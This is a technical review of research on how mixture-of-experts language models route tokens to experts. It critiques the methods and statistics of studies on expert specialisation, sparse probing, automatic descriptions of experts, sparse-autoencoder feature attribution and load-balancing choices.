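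They also examined which tokens the committee experts process in OLMoE and Qwen3. Words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial terms were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning structure and grammar, while peripheral experts handle subject knowledge. However, they linked a token to a committee expert only if it activated that expert in at least three domains. A term that appears only in chemistry can't meet this condition, so the method favours general words. Activation by "Suppose" is also weak evidence that an expert contributes to reasoning.

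### One expert's output in DeepSeekMoE

*MoE Lens* also found that a few experts receive much of the routing, but took this as evidence of specialisation. It studied DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared experts and picks 6 of 64 routed experts per token. On texts such as English books, French questions and school mathematics, "very few experts" handled over half of the routing decisions. An expert can account for only one of the six decisions made for each token in a layer, so if the figure covers all decisions together, at least four experts must be involved. If there were exactly four, each would run for more than 75 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 9.4 per cent if all routed experts were used equally.

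This is specialisation only if the use of experts depends on the input, with different experts dominating in mathematics than in French, for example. The same experts could instead dominate in every domain, forming something like a standing committee. Counting how many experts receive half of the routing cannot distinguish the two cases.

The main experiment in *MoE Lens* used early decoding, which predicts the next token from a hidden state partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. The researchers decoded the state twice, once after adding only the highest-weighted expert's output and once after adding the outputs of all six experts. The predictions were nearly identical. The cosine similarity between the two states, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, was as high as 0.95 in some layers.

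This doesn't show that the top expert alone has the same effect as all six, because both states include the incoming hidden state, which can be much larger than what the experts add. Suppose the incoming state is (10, 0), the six experts together add (0, 2), and the top expert alone adds (0, −1). The resulting states, (10, 2) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though the vector added by the top expert points in the opposite direction to the one added by all six. Comparing only the added vectors would avoid this problem, as would decoding the incoming state with no expert added.

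Running the model with fewer experts gives better evidence. Perplexity rose by only 5 per cent when the model used one routed expert per token instead of six, though its two shared experts presumably kept running. This agrees with the redundancy that Engmann and colleagues found in OLMoE. But the one remaining routed expert can differ from token to token, so the result reveals little about whether any particular expert serves one subject or all of them.

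### Shared experts and subject biases in the same layer

A layer can contain both general experts and experts with a subject bias, even under an even load. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and runs 8 of them for each token (k = 8), so an even load means that each expert runs on an eighth of the tokens. One expert runs on "which", question marks and other tokens that together make up an eighth of the text in every subject. Its lift on law is 1, because it runs as often on legal text as on text overall. If the final token of an exam question is of this kind, the audit would also find the expert active in every domain.

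A second expert runs for 12 per cent of ordinary words in any subject and for 40 per cent of legal terms. If legal terms make up a fifth of legal text and occur nowhere else, the expert runs for 17.6 per cent of legal tokens and 12.3 per cent of all tokens. Its lift on law is 1.4, a real bias that would be easy to detect in a large sample. Yet only about 7 per cent of the tokens it processes come from legal text, and a method that examines only the last token of each question might miss the bias.

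The results for layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite fit this mixture. Wang and colleagues found that three experts were among the top six in all nine domains, while another six were among the top six in between one and seven domains. The third step of their method also requires a domain's routing to be distinct from other domains' routing. So the subject seems to have some effect on the routing, even at the last token of an exam question.

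An expert that serves many subjects may process them differently. Zhou and colleagues examined individual neurons within the experts of six models and selected the most important 6.25 or 12.5 per cent for each domain, using a score that ignores the size of the routing weights. The selected sets overlapped by 68 to 81 per cent within a domain but by only 19 to 37 per cent between domains. Part of this gap arises because different domains use different experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated how low the overlap between domains could fall if the ranking of neurons within each expert stayed the same. They concluded that routing alone could not explain the gap, so the important neurons within an expert also depend on the domain, which a count of routing decisions would not show.

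The evidence is strongest for code and scientific papers, which have distinctive formats, and weaker for mathematics, where some of it comes from synthetic exercises. It is weakest for law, which Wang and colleagues combine with business. A fairer test would use the same subjects in several formats, such as judgments and exams in law and papers and exams in chemistry, and count where every token is routed. An expert that specialises in law should have a high lift on both kinds of legal text and neither kind of chemistry text, while one that specialises in exams should have a high lift on the exams in both subjects.

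## Do experts have narrower roles that subject labels miss?

An expert with a narrow role can look almost unspecialised when researchers count routing by subject. Suppose a layer uses each expert for 12.5 per cent of all tokens, and one expert runs for 60 per cent of Java tokens but only 10 per cent of other code tokens. If Java makes up a tenth of the code tokens, this expert runs for 15 per cent of them overall. That is only 1.2 times its rate across all tokens, while its rate on Java is 4.8 times as high.

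Two studies from 2026 looked for narrower roles without starting from a list of subjects. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe experts from text samples. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues traced features of a layer's output back to the experts that produced them, and found one expert for Java and another for front-end web code.

### Probing single neurons

An expert turns a token's hidden state into a list of internal values, called neurons, and computes its output from them. Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. An expert processes only some of the tokens, so it might rely less on superposition.

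Herbst and colleagues tested the idea with sparse probing, which measures how few neurons are enough to recognise a concept. They compared six MoEs with six dense models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, denominators in formulas, loops in code and words in capitals. For each concept, they proceeded as follows:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it. For a dense layer, keep them all.
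3. Pick the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples, from 1 neuron up to 64.
4. Train a simple classifier on these neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.
5. Report the result for the best layer of a dense model, or the best expert in any layer of an MoE.

Herbst and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true examples found). A single neuron in the best expert often gave a nearly perfect score. Dense models did clearly worse with one neuron but partly caught up with more. MoEs that activate a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. They conclude that sparser routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

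However, the fifth step gives the MoEs many more chances, and it gives the sparsest ones the most.

| MoE | Share of experts active | Experts searched | Dense model for comparison | Layers searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | Pythia-12B | 36 |

In the single-neuron test, Herbst and colleagues try one neuron per layer in Qwen3-4B, 36 in all, and one per expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 6,144 in all. The expert classifiers also have smaller test sets. At an even load, a Qwen3 expert receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for testing, while a dense layer has 1,250 test tokens. If every classifier had a true accuracy of 90 per cent, each expert's would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of getting all 78 right, so one or two of the 6,144 would do so by luck. The best of the 36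 layers would typically reach only about 92 per cent. Herbst and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the best expert, so luck probably raises its score.

The second step may raise the scores too. Suppose a router sends an expert 1,250 of a concept's 2,500 examples but only 125 of the 2,500 non-examples. A classifier that ignores the neurons and labels every token an example would then have an F1 of 0.95. The same classifier would score 0.67 on a dense layer, where the classes stay balanced. Herbst and colleagues do not mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering them. Without rebalancing, a high score may only reflect how well the router separated the concept's examples from the non-examples.

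In their comparison within one model family, OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model. OLMoE uses about a billion parameters per token and OLMo-7B uses seven times as many, so a larger number of active parameters can't explain OLMoE's advantage. But the comparison is still between the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE and the best of 32 layers in OLMo-7B.

The link with sparsity is also uncertain because the MoEs differ in many other ways. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3's have 768, and the two models come from different developers with different training data. A fair test would involve training models that differ only in their share of active experts. It would also balance the classes within each expert's tokens, and use separate sets of tokens to choose the best expert and to score it.

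### Describing experts automatically

The automatic descriptions do not depend on the probing result. Herbst and colleagues applied their method to every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly 1,100 experts in all. For each expert, they ranked text snippets by how far the expert moves the hidden state, measured as the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight.

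For each expert, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, saw 20 of the 40 snippets with the highest peaks, along with the tokens that the expert promoted at those peaks, and wrote a description of 3 to 12 words. A second copy of the model then received the description and 20 new snippets, ten from the same expert's top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer, and had to decide which ones fitted the description. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and many of those for Qwen3 were above 0.9.

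Answering "yes" to all 20 test snippets already gives an F1 of 0.67, and a vague description that fits all ten of the expert's snippets and half of the others scores 0.80. Descriptions that are too narrow score much lower. One OLMoE expert predicts how many kinds of abbreviations, words and file paths continue, but "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets that Gemini was shown, so Gemini described it as an expert for common abbreviations. That description fitted three of the expert's ten test snippets and none of the others, so its F1 was 0.46 even though 13 of the 20 answers were right. An F1 above 0.8 is therefore good evidence that a description captures something about the expert's peaks, but weak evidence that the description is specific.

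Many of the published descriptions are not specific. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 20 of the 64 descriptions begin with "mid-word" or "sub-word". One expert handles "mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns", and another "mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms". These descriptions would hardly help anyone tell the two experts apart. The test would have been stricter if the ten other snippets had come from experts with similar descriptions.

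The descriptions also cover only an expert's 40 highest peaks, although an OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the sample's two million tokens if the load were even. The test snippets come from the same 40 peaks, so the score doesn't show whether the description fits the rest of the expert's work. Drawing some of the snippets at random from all those the expert processed would show this.

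### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predict what experts do in new sentences. They picked ten experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. Gemini wrote 20 short texts for each expert, using only the expert's description. Each text had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

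They measured promotion by direct logit attribution. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and a vector for that token. The final hidden state is a sum that includes every expert's weighted output, so one can calculate each expert's direct contribution to the score separately, approximating only the final rescaling of the hidden state. In the toy layer from the beginning, the weighted outputs of experts 1 and 2 were (0.62, 0) and (−0.38, 0.76). If the vector for "room" is (0.5, 1), expert 1 adds 0.31 to the score and expert 2 adds 0.57, even though expert 2 has the smaller routing weight.

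In most of the texts written for an expert, that expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, so this means only that the expert ran. The expert did not run in 80 per cent of cases on texts written for other experts, which Herbst and colleagues present as evidence that it responds selectively.

The 80 per cent figure is about what chance would produce. If the router picked eight of 64 experts at random, a given expert would be absent for 87.5 per cent of tokens. Herbst and colleagues measured routing on the trigger word and, where a word had several tokens, used the one with the highest routing weight. For a word of two independently routed tokens, the expert would be absent from both 77 per cent of the time. Triggers may also span several words, which would give the expert more chances to appear. The control texts therefore show how often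 the expert runs anyway, not that it avoids other kinds of text.

The experts ran on more than half of the texts written for them and about a fifth of the others, so Gemini's descriptions still predict routing on text it had not seen when it wrote them.

The evidence about output is weaker. Direct logit attribution calculates an expert's contribution without switching the expert off, so it doesn't show what the model would lose without it. It also leaves out the expert's influence on later layers (11 of them for an expert in layer 4). Comparing the target with an unrelated word in the same text would show whether the expert promotes the target in particular.

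### Tasks, subjects and pieces of words

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, rather than in subjects or simple token processing. Their example of a bracket expert in OLMoE's last layer fits this conclusion well. It runs on many kinds of token within formulas and promotes closing braces, and its description had a perfect F1 score. Its divergence score also rises when the categories are finer, but this is weak support because such scores tend to rise for any expert.

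Some of their other examples fit the two views they reject. One expert in layer 4 of OLMoE works mostly on patents and legal citations, and they acknowledge that such experts are close to domain experts. Another, in layer 14, promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell". In layer 25 of ERNIE, several descriptions are mostly letter patterns, such as words beginning with "al", "sl" or "gl", so these experts seem to process particular tokens. The descriptions therefore support a mixture of roles better than any single role.

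The role-playing expert also shows why a list of an expert's input tokens can miss its role. The router sends it mainly common words such as "and" and "of", at points where game terms are likely to follow. Using 5,000 vocabulary clusters, Herbst and colleagues found that this expert diverged from the layer's average by only 0.10 for the tokens it received but by 0.42 for those it promoted. An expert in layer 9 that handles fragments of Asian and African names diverged more for the tokens it received (0.18) than for those it promoted (0.13).

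### Splitting a feature's activation over the experts

Zhuo and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of token lists or subject counts. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often describe these features more easily than single neurons. They trained a separate SAE for the MoE output of each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each dictionary has 1,048,576 features, of which at most 100 are active for a token.

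Because a layer adds up its experts' outputs, the activation of each feature divides exactly among them:

1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of its experts' outputs, y = Σ g_j E_j(x).
2. An active feature i has the activation f_i = w_i · y + b_i, where w_i is a vector and b_i a constant that the SAE has learned.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives f_i = Σ g_j (w_i · E_j(x)) + b_i. Each term of the sum is one expert's contribution to the feature.
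4. Negative contributions count as zero. Dividing each positive one by their total gives the expert's share for this token.
5. The average of an expert's share over all tokens on which the feature is active is its contribution fraction. If this is at least 0.2, the expert "dominates" the feature.

The calculation is the same as in direct logit attribution, but it uses a feature's vector instead of a word's. In the toy layer, a feature with the vector (0.5, 1) receives 0.31 from expert 1 and 0.57 from expert 2. Their shares are therefore 35 and 65 per cent, although their routing weights are 0.62 and 0.38.

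The fourth step can hide opposing contributions from experts. For a feature with the vector (1, 0), expert 1 contributes 0.62 and expert 2 contributes −0.38, so the activation is 0.24 before adding the constant. The method gives expert 1 a share of 100 per cent, although expert 2 cancelled more than half of its contribution. Zhuo and colleagues ignore negative contributions because they can observe these only when the feature stays active, which would bias any statistics on them.

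### How much concentration chance would produce

For each token and active feature, Zhuo and colleagues ranked the eight experts from largest to smallest share, then averaged the shares at each rank. They compared these averages with the routing weights, also sorted from largest to smallest. The last column of the table shows a random split, made by taking eight independent draws from the same exponential distribution and dividing each by their sum.

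| Rank | Routing weight, layer 30 | Contribution share, layer 30 | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.512 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.185 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

Zhuo and colleagues correctly conclude that the experts' contributions are much more concentrated than the routing weights. But the routing weights are a weak baseline, because sorting any uneven numbers puts a large one first. For the random split, the largest share averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) / 8 = 0.34, even though no expert specialises in any feature.

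They checked whether ignoring negative contributions causes the concentration and found that it removes an average of only 1.29 of the eight experts in layer 30. The largest share in the random split rises to 0.37 with seven experts and 0.41 with six, so the effect is modest. Uneven routing weights would raise that share further, as would a distribution more uneven than the exponential. The measured 0.51 is probably still above chance, but by much less than the comparison with 0.23 suggests.

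Even a large first share does not show specialisation, because a different expert could come first each time the feature is active. The contribution fraction avoids this problem by tracking each expert across tokens. The next table gives the percentage of features by the number of experts that dominate them. In the last column, each feature always uses the same eight experts, which divide its activation in fixed random proportions drawn as before.

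| Dominant experts | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 | Random proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| One | 57.4 | 62.1 | 56.7 | 38.2 |
| Two | 32.5 | 23.0 | 36.0 | 51.4 |
| Three or more | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

Zhuo and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.2 by comparing it with 1/128, each expert's share if all 128 contributed equally. But a narrow feature is active on similar tokens, which the router may send to nearly the same eight experts every time. An equal share would then be 1/8, or 0.125, not far below the threshold. If those eight experts' shares were random, 90 per cent of features would have one or two dominant experts, which is within the measured range of 85 to 93 per cent.

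The share of features with exactly one dominant expert is clearly higher than in the random case, even though the random case assumes completely consistent routing. Less consistent routing would average out the differences between experts. The results are therefore good evidence that the same experts return when a feature is active, but weaker evidence that features are divided among experts beyond what consistent routing and uneven outputs would produce. Repeating the analysis on a model with a frozen random router would help separate these two explanations. The SAE needs a similar control, because Herbst and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found interpretable features even in randomly initialised models.

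Different experts rarely dominate the same features. In layer 30, the average Jaccard index between two experts' sets of dominated features is 0.0016. This is not separate evidence of specialisation, because most features have only one dominant expert and so cannot be shared. If the features with several dominant experts were spread evenly over all pairs of experts, the index would still be only about 0.002.

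About 40 per cent of expert pairs in layer 30 share no features, while the tenth of pairs with the highest overlap index accounts for 78.5 per cent of all sharing. GPT-5.5, a language model, later placed both experts in the same subject group for 19 of the 20 pairs with the highest index, compared with 12.8 per cent of all pairs. The shared features influence the descriptions of both experts, which could make the same grouping more likely, but they make up a median of only 12.3 per cent of these experts' feature sets. Experts with neighbouring roles therefore do seem to share features.

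### The Java expert and its neighbours

To find out what the experts in layer 30 do, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 features from each expert's set. GPT-5.5 described each feature from the tokens it promotes or suppresses and from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random. The researchers added the random passages, a useful safeguard, because the strongest ones were often very similar and led GPT-5.5 towards wording they happened to share.

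They then asked GPT-5.5 how many of the descriptions fitted a given theme. The table compares four experts with a sample from the other 127. The last column shows the estimated share of each theme that the expert dominates, assuming all experts' sets are the same size.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features | Estimated part of the theme it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
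| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% | 26% |
| 57 | Front-end development | 78.6% | 3.5% | 15% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% | 24% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% | 6% |

The difference between the third and fourth columns is too large to be explained by noise in samples of this size. These experts' features are much narrower than "code" or "mathematics". Only 1.9 per cent of the other experts' features are about Java, but there are so many other experts that together they have nearly three times as many Java features as expert 50. Judging by its features, expert 50 can fairly be called a Java expert, but calling it "the Java expert" would be misleading. The estimate of the other experts' Java features is rough, because sets differ in size and GPT-5.5 may have counted some features wrongly.

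The percentages also give every feature equal weight, so a feature active once in a billion tokens counts as much as one active in every file. Java features might make up most of an expert's set and still account for little of its activity on ordinary text. A large dictionary can also split one concept into many narrow features, which would give that concept more weight. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge the splitting problem. Weighting each feature by how often and how strongly it is active would give a better estimate of what the expert mostly does.

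Such features can add information that a token list lacks. The tokens Expert 72 processes most are words such as "the" and "of", but its features concern algorithms and physical exercise. One feature is active only at the symbol "<=" in the loop condition of a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. Counting how often the symbol appears would not distinguish this use from any other.

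Many experts, including Expert 72, have more than one subject. GPT-5.5 gave each of the 128 experts a short label based on the most frequent words in its feature descriptions. At least a dozen labels combine themes with no obvious connection, such as "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The labels probably understate this mixing, because GPT-5.5 had to use at most nine words, drop the lighter themes if they did not all fit, and describe what set the expert apart from others.

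This agrees with the hypothesis in *RouterInterp* that each expert specialises in a collection of separate fine-grained features instead of one coherent domain. Such an expert could have several narrow roles but no short name that describes them all. The hypothesis would also explain why broad subject counts show so little, because a lift on "religion" or "games" would capture only one part of the collection and mix it with much text that the expert does not handle.

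Some experts have roles other than subjects, such as punctuation, garbled characters and numeric tables. When GPT-5.5 grouped the 128 labels into 11 domains, 36 experts fell under text form, language, or names and identifiers, compared with 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. The number of experts in each domain may depend on the texts that Zhuo and colleagues used, a quarter of which were worked reasoning. They suggest that these numbers reflect Qwen3's training data, but call this a conjecture because Qwen3's developers have not disclosed the mix.

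The SAE also leaves unexplained 25.1 per cent of the variance in the output of layer 30, where the labels come from, compared with 12.6 per cent in layer 4 and 7.6 per cent in layer 46. The division among experts is exact for the features but does not cover this unexplained variance. The labelled evidence is also limited to one layer of one model.

The division also can't be used to predict what would happen if an expert were removed, because other experts might take over and a different set of 100 features might become active. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesise that removing an expert mainly affects the features it dominates. A test for expert 50 could remove it and check whether the model's predictions worsen much more on Java than on Python.

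## Why are similar inputs sent to the same experts, and which training choices change this?

The router chooses experts using only the token's hidden state. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues argue that this is enough to explain why similar inputs share experts. They attribute specialisation to how the model represents its inputs, not to the routing mechanism, and say the resulting patterns are often hard for people to interpret.

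### Close hidden states get close scores

The router scores expert i with the dot product r_i · x, where r_i is the router's vector for that expert and x is the token's hidden state. For a second token with hidden state x′, the score differs by r_i · (x − x′). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the difference is at most |r_i| × |x − x′|. If the two hidden states are close, every expert's score is nearly the same for both tokens, so the router will usually pick the same experts.

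In the toy layer from the beginning, a token with the hidden state (2, 1) goes to experts 1 and 2. Every token whose hidden state is within 1.34 of that point goes to the same two experts, because a change that small can't raise the router score of expert 3 or 4 above that of expert 1 or 2.

Wang and colleagues prove a sharper version of this bound. Hidden states differ mostly along a limited number of directions, so the router's response to those directions matters most. If P is the matrix of router vectors and Π keeps only the main directions, then

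‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + a remainder for the other directions.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the remainder is negligible when Π keeps 1,200 directions. But the actual differences between scores were far below the bound.

A small remainder also doesn't guarantee that the router picks the same experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions of the 2,048 in the hidden states, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens. Some of these changes may be experts swapping ranks within the chosen set. Others probably come from near-ties, where a tiny difference in score decides which expert runs.

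The main evidence comes from the middle layers of five released models. For every pair of tokens in 16 web texts, Wang and colleagues compared the distance between the hidden states with the distance between the router's scores. Tokens with similar hidden states consistently had similar scores. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of whole texts, drawn from 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones. Texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Mixed pairs, with one text of each kind, had less similar hidden states, which would explain why studies find different experts for different domains.

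### Load balancing and what all tokens share

The hidden states of tokens in a text often share a large part. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is the shared part and ξ is the token's own part. Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to the one with the higher score. The shared part adds 3 to expert 1's score and nothing to expert 2's, while a token's own part changes each score by at most 1. Expert 1 then always scores at least 2 and expert 2 at most 1, so every token goes to expert 1.

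Load balancing penalises uneven use of the experts. The router can even out the load by making the part that tokens share add the same amount to both experts' scores. Adding a constant to every score changes neither their order nor the softmax, so only the tokens' own parts then affect the choice. The proof assumes small scores and a simplified penalty. In real training the router also has to help prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect the penalty to weaken the shared part's influence but not remove it.

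In gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing penalty, hidden states become more alike with depth, but the routing does not become more alike after layer 11. The router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without such a penalty, shows no sign of its router suppressing this direction.

The two models also had different optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight updates: AdamW for gpt-oss and Muon for Trinity. Trinity's hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. A second comparison, between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, has the same confound. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* credits Muon itself with more balanced expert use, which is a further reason to suspect the optimiser. Training one architecture with each optimiser,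 with and without the penalty, would separate the two causes.

### One word in two contexts, one problem from many writers

Hidden states depend on context as well as on the token, so the geometric account predicts that the same word can go to different experts in different contexts. Wang and colleagues put "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text and ran both through gpt-oss-20b. The experts chosen for the word in the two texts overlapped strongly in the first layer and less in later ones. They got a similar result with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. *OpenMoE* reports that routing hardly depends on context. Wang and colleagues attribute that finding to insufficient training, but two examples from another model can't establish this.

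In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems, each attempted four times by 60 language models, and ran them through three MoEs. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the routing, then compared these sets using the Jaccard index. Within one MoE, the sets overlapped by about 60 per cent, both for solutions to the same problem written by different language models and for solutions to different problems written by the same one. The overlap was far higher between repeated attempts by one language model at one problem.

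The abstract describes this as overlap "between different models", meaning the models that wrote the texts. The same MoE processed both texts in each comparison, so the result does not show whether separately trained MoEs develop similar experts.

The 60 per cent figure is also hard to judge by itself, because random sets would overlap just as much if each contained three quarters of the experts. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and suggests that a writer's style, format and length affect routing about as much as the particular problem does. But all the texts are solutions to competition mathematics, so the experiment is not evidence against experts that specialise in mathematics as a whole.

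### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Similar routing on two prompts may not predict similar routing on their answers. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini three pairs of requests: to explain two concepts in the same style, to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and to solve competition problems in different languages. Within each pair, the model used nearly the same experts while processing the prompts. Once it began to write, the similarity remained high for some pairs and fell sharply for others.

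In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an unrelated passage about the history of Wimbledon were sent to nearly the same experts. The overlap fell as the model wrote its answer to the question. To test how general this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The prediction loss on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10 per cent. It rose much more when the text included answers, so the removed experts did contribute.

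Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because gpt-oss begins its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt. The late layers may already be preparing that opening. Removing the special formatting that marks a conversation reduced the effect, and a version of ERNIE-4.5 that does not write out its reasoning showed no comparable collapse. The explanation is plausible but untested. It is also another reason to be cautious about the "standing committees" in exam prompts.

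### Does geometry explain specialisation away?

According to the abstract, similarity between hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The bound supports sufficiency, except when experts' scores are nearly tied. It does not support necessity, which the paper's plots contradict, because tokens with very different hidden states sometimes have similar scores. The router reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to a few dozen scores, so many different hidden states must produce the same choice of experts. In the toy layer, the hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1.5) point 63 degrees apart, but both go to experts 1 and 2. The model may therefore represent texts on law and chemistry very differently even if they share experts.

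The other claim, that specialisation belongs to the representations and not to the routing, changes the explanation for specialisation but does not refute it. If French tokens go to the same expert because their hidden states are similar, that expert still receives French text and can learn to process it. The hidden states also depend on the routing, because training adjusts the whole model together. When researchers froze a random router, the rest of the model could adapt its hidden states to that router. In Wang and colleagues' own test, the router was less confident on shuffled and reversed texts than on normal ones, which also indicates that a trained router fits its training data.

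*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives one way routing and experts shape each other. When a token with hidden state x goes to an expert, the update from the prediction loss adds multiples of x to the router's vector for that expert and to the input weights of each of the expert's neurons. Experts that do not run receive no such update. Over training, an expert and its router vector therefore accumulate multiples of the same tokens' hidden states.

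Measurements on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B fit this derivation. On 1,000 Wikipedia titles, experts with higher router scores also had stronger internal responses. Ahrac and colleagues then removed the router's direction from the input of the chosen experts, while keeping the same experts and routing weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing other directions that the same experts use typically did. The experts therefore rely on the feature the router used to select them, which would be surprising if routing only reflected the representations.

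Ahrac and colleagues also built a router with no learned weights. It keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends each token to the experts whose averages are closest to it in direction, with a correction for load. A one-billion-parameter model reached a training perplexity of 15.40 with this router and 15.01 with a learned one. They take this as evidence that learned routers mostly track such averages. But frozen random routers also come close to learned ones in perplexity, so the small gap shows that the method works but doesn't establish that learned routers use it.

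### Balancing over a few texts or a whole batch

The training choice with the best evidence is the number of texts over which developers balance the experts' load. A large training run splits each batch across many processors. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that common software computes the balancing penalty separately on each processor, often for only a few texts. If these are all code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code across every expert. *ST-MoE*'s developers suspected the same mechanism when they found no experts that specialised in particular languages.

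Wang and colleagues' argument about shared directions offers an explanation. In a small batch of code, the tokens all share the features that mark them as code, and balancing encourages the router to ignore those features. In a large mixed batch, the same features distinguish code from other tokens, so the router can use them and still keep the load even.

Qiu and colleagues had the processors exchange their counts of how often each expert ran, and computed the penalty from the combined counts. For the largest model, they added the counts over several steps to approximate the whole batch. Each pair of rows in the table compares two runs of the same model.

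| Model, total parameters | Texts balanced over | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6% |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5% |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0% |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8% |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0% |
| 43 billion | 128, with accumulated counts | 5.779 | 57.3% |

Routing also changed. With small batches, no expert ran for more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics, but with whole batches many ran for more than 20 per cent of mathematics tokens. The smallest model uses 4 of 64 experts per token, so at an even load each expert would run for 6.25 per cent of tokens, and a rate of 20 per cent would be a lift of about 3.2. The Chinese domains shared many of their most-used experts, with little overlap with those used most for code. Domains with more general English text had few dominant experts.

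A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which might have caused the improvement. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the penalty on a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a small batch contains. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the whole batch, so the variety of the tokens matters more than their number. But the test measured only performance, so it does not directly show that variety also causes the stronger specialisation. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on specialisation is mainly how often each expert was selected.

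Reducing the small-batch penalty to an eighth of its weight was no substitute for using whole batches, as it lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. In longer runs of the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 with small batches throughout and 7.199 with whole batches throughout. Switching to whole batches after a tenth of training gave 7.283, so the switch recovered only part of the benefit. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the router settles early.

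*MoE Routing Testbed* provides evidence from 98 training configurations that the scope of balancing matters. Its small models have one MoE layer and learn from Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. The paper measures "routing purity", the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. When balancing covered a single text, configurations with higher purity used experts less evenly. Balancing over more texts weakened this tradeoff, while the choice among four balancing methods made little difference. The pattern also held in a model 35 times larger. But languages in different scripts are the easiest domains to separate, and purity leaves out tokens that are not clearly typical of one language, such as digits and punctuation. The effects would probably be smaller for subjects within one language.

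Ahrac and colleagues think the balancing penalty itself is harmful because it adds a multiple of every token's hidden state to every router vector. They trained two models from the same starting weights, one with the penalty and one that instead balanced the load by adjusting a constant added to each expert's score. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was between 0.57 and 0.63 with the penalty and between 0.13 and 0.32 without it. The first model also had a penalty on large router scores, so the balancing penalty may not be the only cause of the difference.

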